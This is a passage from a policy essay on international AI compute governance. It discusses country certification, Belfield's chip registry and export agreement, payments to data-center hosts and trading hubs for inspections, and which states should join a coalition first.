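A coalition can also make access to chips and markets depend on how well a government polices its territory. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organization that would certify countries, not companies, if their governments oversaw AI development properly. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips. The organization could make these trade limits a condition of certification, so that no country could keep its certificate while supplying a haven for unregulated AI.

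The oversight would apply to large projects. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that Trager and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues would ban training above that threshold, while certification would allow it under supervision.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would use only chips as leverage. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced ones only to countries that complied with the safeguards of an international AI agency. Belfield would build the system in stages:

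1. Each chip gets a unique identifier, and a registry records its owner. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Sellers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors check a random sample.
3. New chips include security features, such as a way to confirm their location by measuring how quickly they answer a signal.
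4. Members stop supplying countries that stay outside the agency's system.

Chips become outdated quickly, so a country can't stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. Belfield argues that members would have no reason to supply a "compute haven," the AI equivalent of a tax haven, because it would undercut their own security and industries.

Trade limits reverse the selection problem created by uniform payments, which are most attractive to states that give up nothing for them. If the coalition threatened to withhold chips from every uncertified country, it would put the most pressure on states that want many chips, which are the ones whose restraint matters most. Malaysia could lose an industry, while Saint Lucia would hardly notice.

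Belfield expects the threat to encourage smuggling and national chip industries, and acknowledges that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE might resent it. The threat would also be less effective if China could supply chips to the excluded countries, but Tan reports that Chinese suppliers have few to spare for now.

Leading states can also reward cooperation. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, divided the world into three groups. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that 18 favored countries would have had nearly free access to advanced chips, while most others would have faced limits. A country in the middle group could have raised its limit by up to 100 percent by aligning its controls with America's. The Trump administration dropped the rule before it took effect, and Fulcrum describes a shift since then toward targeted pressure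 and pursuing smugglers.

Rewarding a state with extra chips for guarding chips is risky, because the state then has more chips to guard and a better chance of building advanced AI itself. Funding inspectors would avoid both problems.

### What a coalition should pay for

The coalition would do better to pay most minor states for services than for promises not to build. It could pay a country that hosts large data centers to identify the renters and admit inspectors, or pay a trading hub to check where servers go after they arrive. Additionality, meaning whether the payment changed what the country did, is also easier to judge for these services. Outsiders can see whether a country has hired inspectors, but they can't see whether a country that promised not to start a frontier project would otherwise have started one.

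The value of a host's cooperation depends on four things:

value = share of the business that the rules stop × share of that business that does not move elsewhere × frontier odds that the business adds × harm

Suppose rented chips in one country raise a foreign developer's chance of reaching the frontier by two percentage points, and its reaching the frontier would cause $1 trillion of harm. The rentals then add $20 billion of expected harm. If inspectors stop half the rentals but four-fifths of those move to other countries, the host's cooperation is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × $20 billion, or $2 billion. If every other possible host adopted equally strict rules, so that none of the stopped rentals could move, the same inspections would be worth $10 billion.

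The other hosts' cooperation is therefore worth $8 billion, even though they have none of this business yet. If there were 20 of them, their cooperation would be worth $400 million each on average, but only if they all took part. This gives a coalition a reason to pay some states that look irrelevant today. That reason applies only to countries with enough electricity and good enough connections to attract a large data center, which leaves out many of the 180 or so minor states.

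A host might accept far less than its cooperation is worth. If it kept a tenth of a $1.2 billion contract like Tencent's, through taxes, wages and electricity sales, it would lose $120 million by turning the customer away. The coalition would have to cover that loss and pay for inspections. A government that knew what its cooperation was worth could hold out for more, as Ukraine did with its warheads, especially if it were the last possible host to sign.

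The table ranks four kinds of minor state by how much the coalition might gain from their help.

| What the state controls | Example | What to ask for | How easily others could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An essential machine or material | Netherlands | Export limits and sales records | With great difficulty |
| Large data centers | Malaysia | Inspections and the identity of renters | Fairly easily |
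| A busy trading hub | Singapore | Checks on buyers and onward shipments | Easily |
| None of these | Saint Lucia | A report if a large cluster appears | Nothing to replace |

Most minor states belong in the last row. Even some rich countries have few AI clusters. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found no publicly known major clusters in Australia, Italy or South Korea. South Korea would still rank high because of its role in the chip supply chain, so a coalition that counted only data centers would miss it.

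Payments for enforcement also need safeguards, because a country can hire inspectors without having them do inspections, and poorly paid officials may take bribes from smugglers. The coalition could withhold part of the money until its own auditors had matched a sample of chips against the registry. If a government couldn't run such a system at all, the coalition would do better to limit how many chips it sold there.

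### Who should join first

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement begins with the United States and China. Countries that joined later would use their police and intelligence services to help locate existing chips. Those that stayed out could face export controls, visa bans and sanctions, and the coalition might disrupt a dangerous project if nothing else worked.

A host would give up less by cooperating if both leading states stopped frontier training first. If Malaysia turned away Chinese developers today, it would lose customers and appear to take America's side. If both leading states had already stopped, their companies would have no frontier training runs to move there, and Malaysia could keep renting out chips for permitted uses. It would then be tempted mainly by business from companies trying to escape the agreement.

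Belfield thinks an international AI agency would more likely begin with American allies and leave China out. That coalition would include the main chip suppliers from the start, so it could make access to chips conditional without waiting for a deal with China. But it would ask Southeast Asian governments to choose between their two largest groups of investors. They would want more in return, and some might buy Chinese chips once enough were available.

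Waiting for the United States and China to agree also risks leaving hosts bound by long contracts. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new computing power for five to seven years. A host that signed such a contract in 2026 might still be committed to it in 2033, and breaking it could mean paying the customer compensation. A coalition could start sooner by paying hosts to include in new contracts a right to inspect and a right to stop any training run that a later international agreement prohibited. Until such an agreement existed, the host could keep the customer and the revenue.
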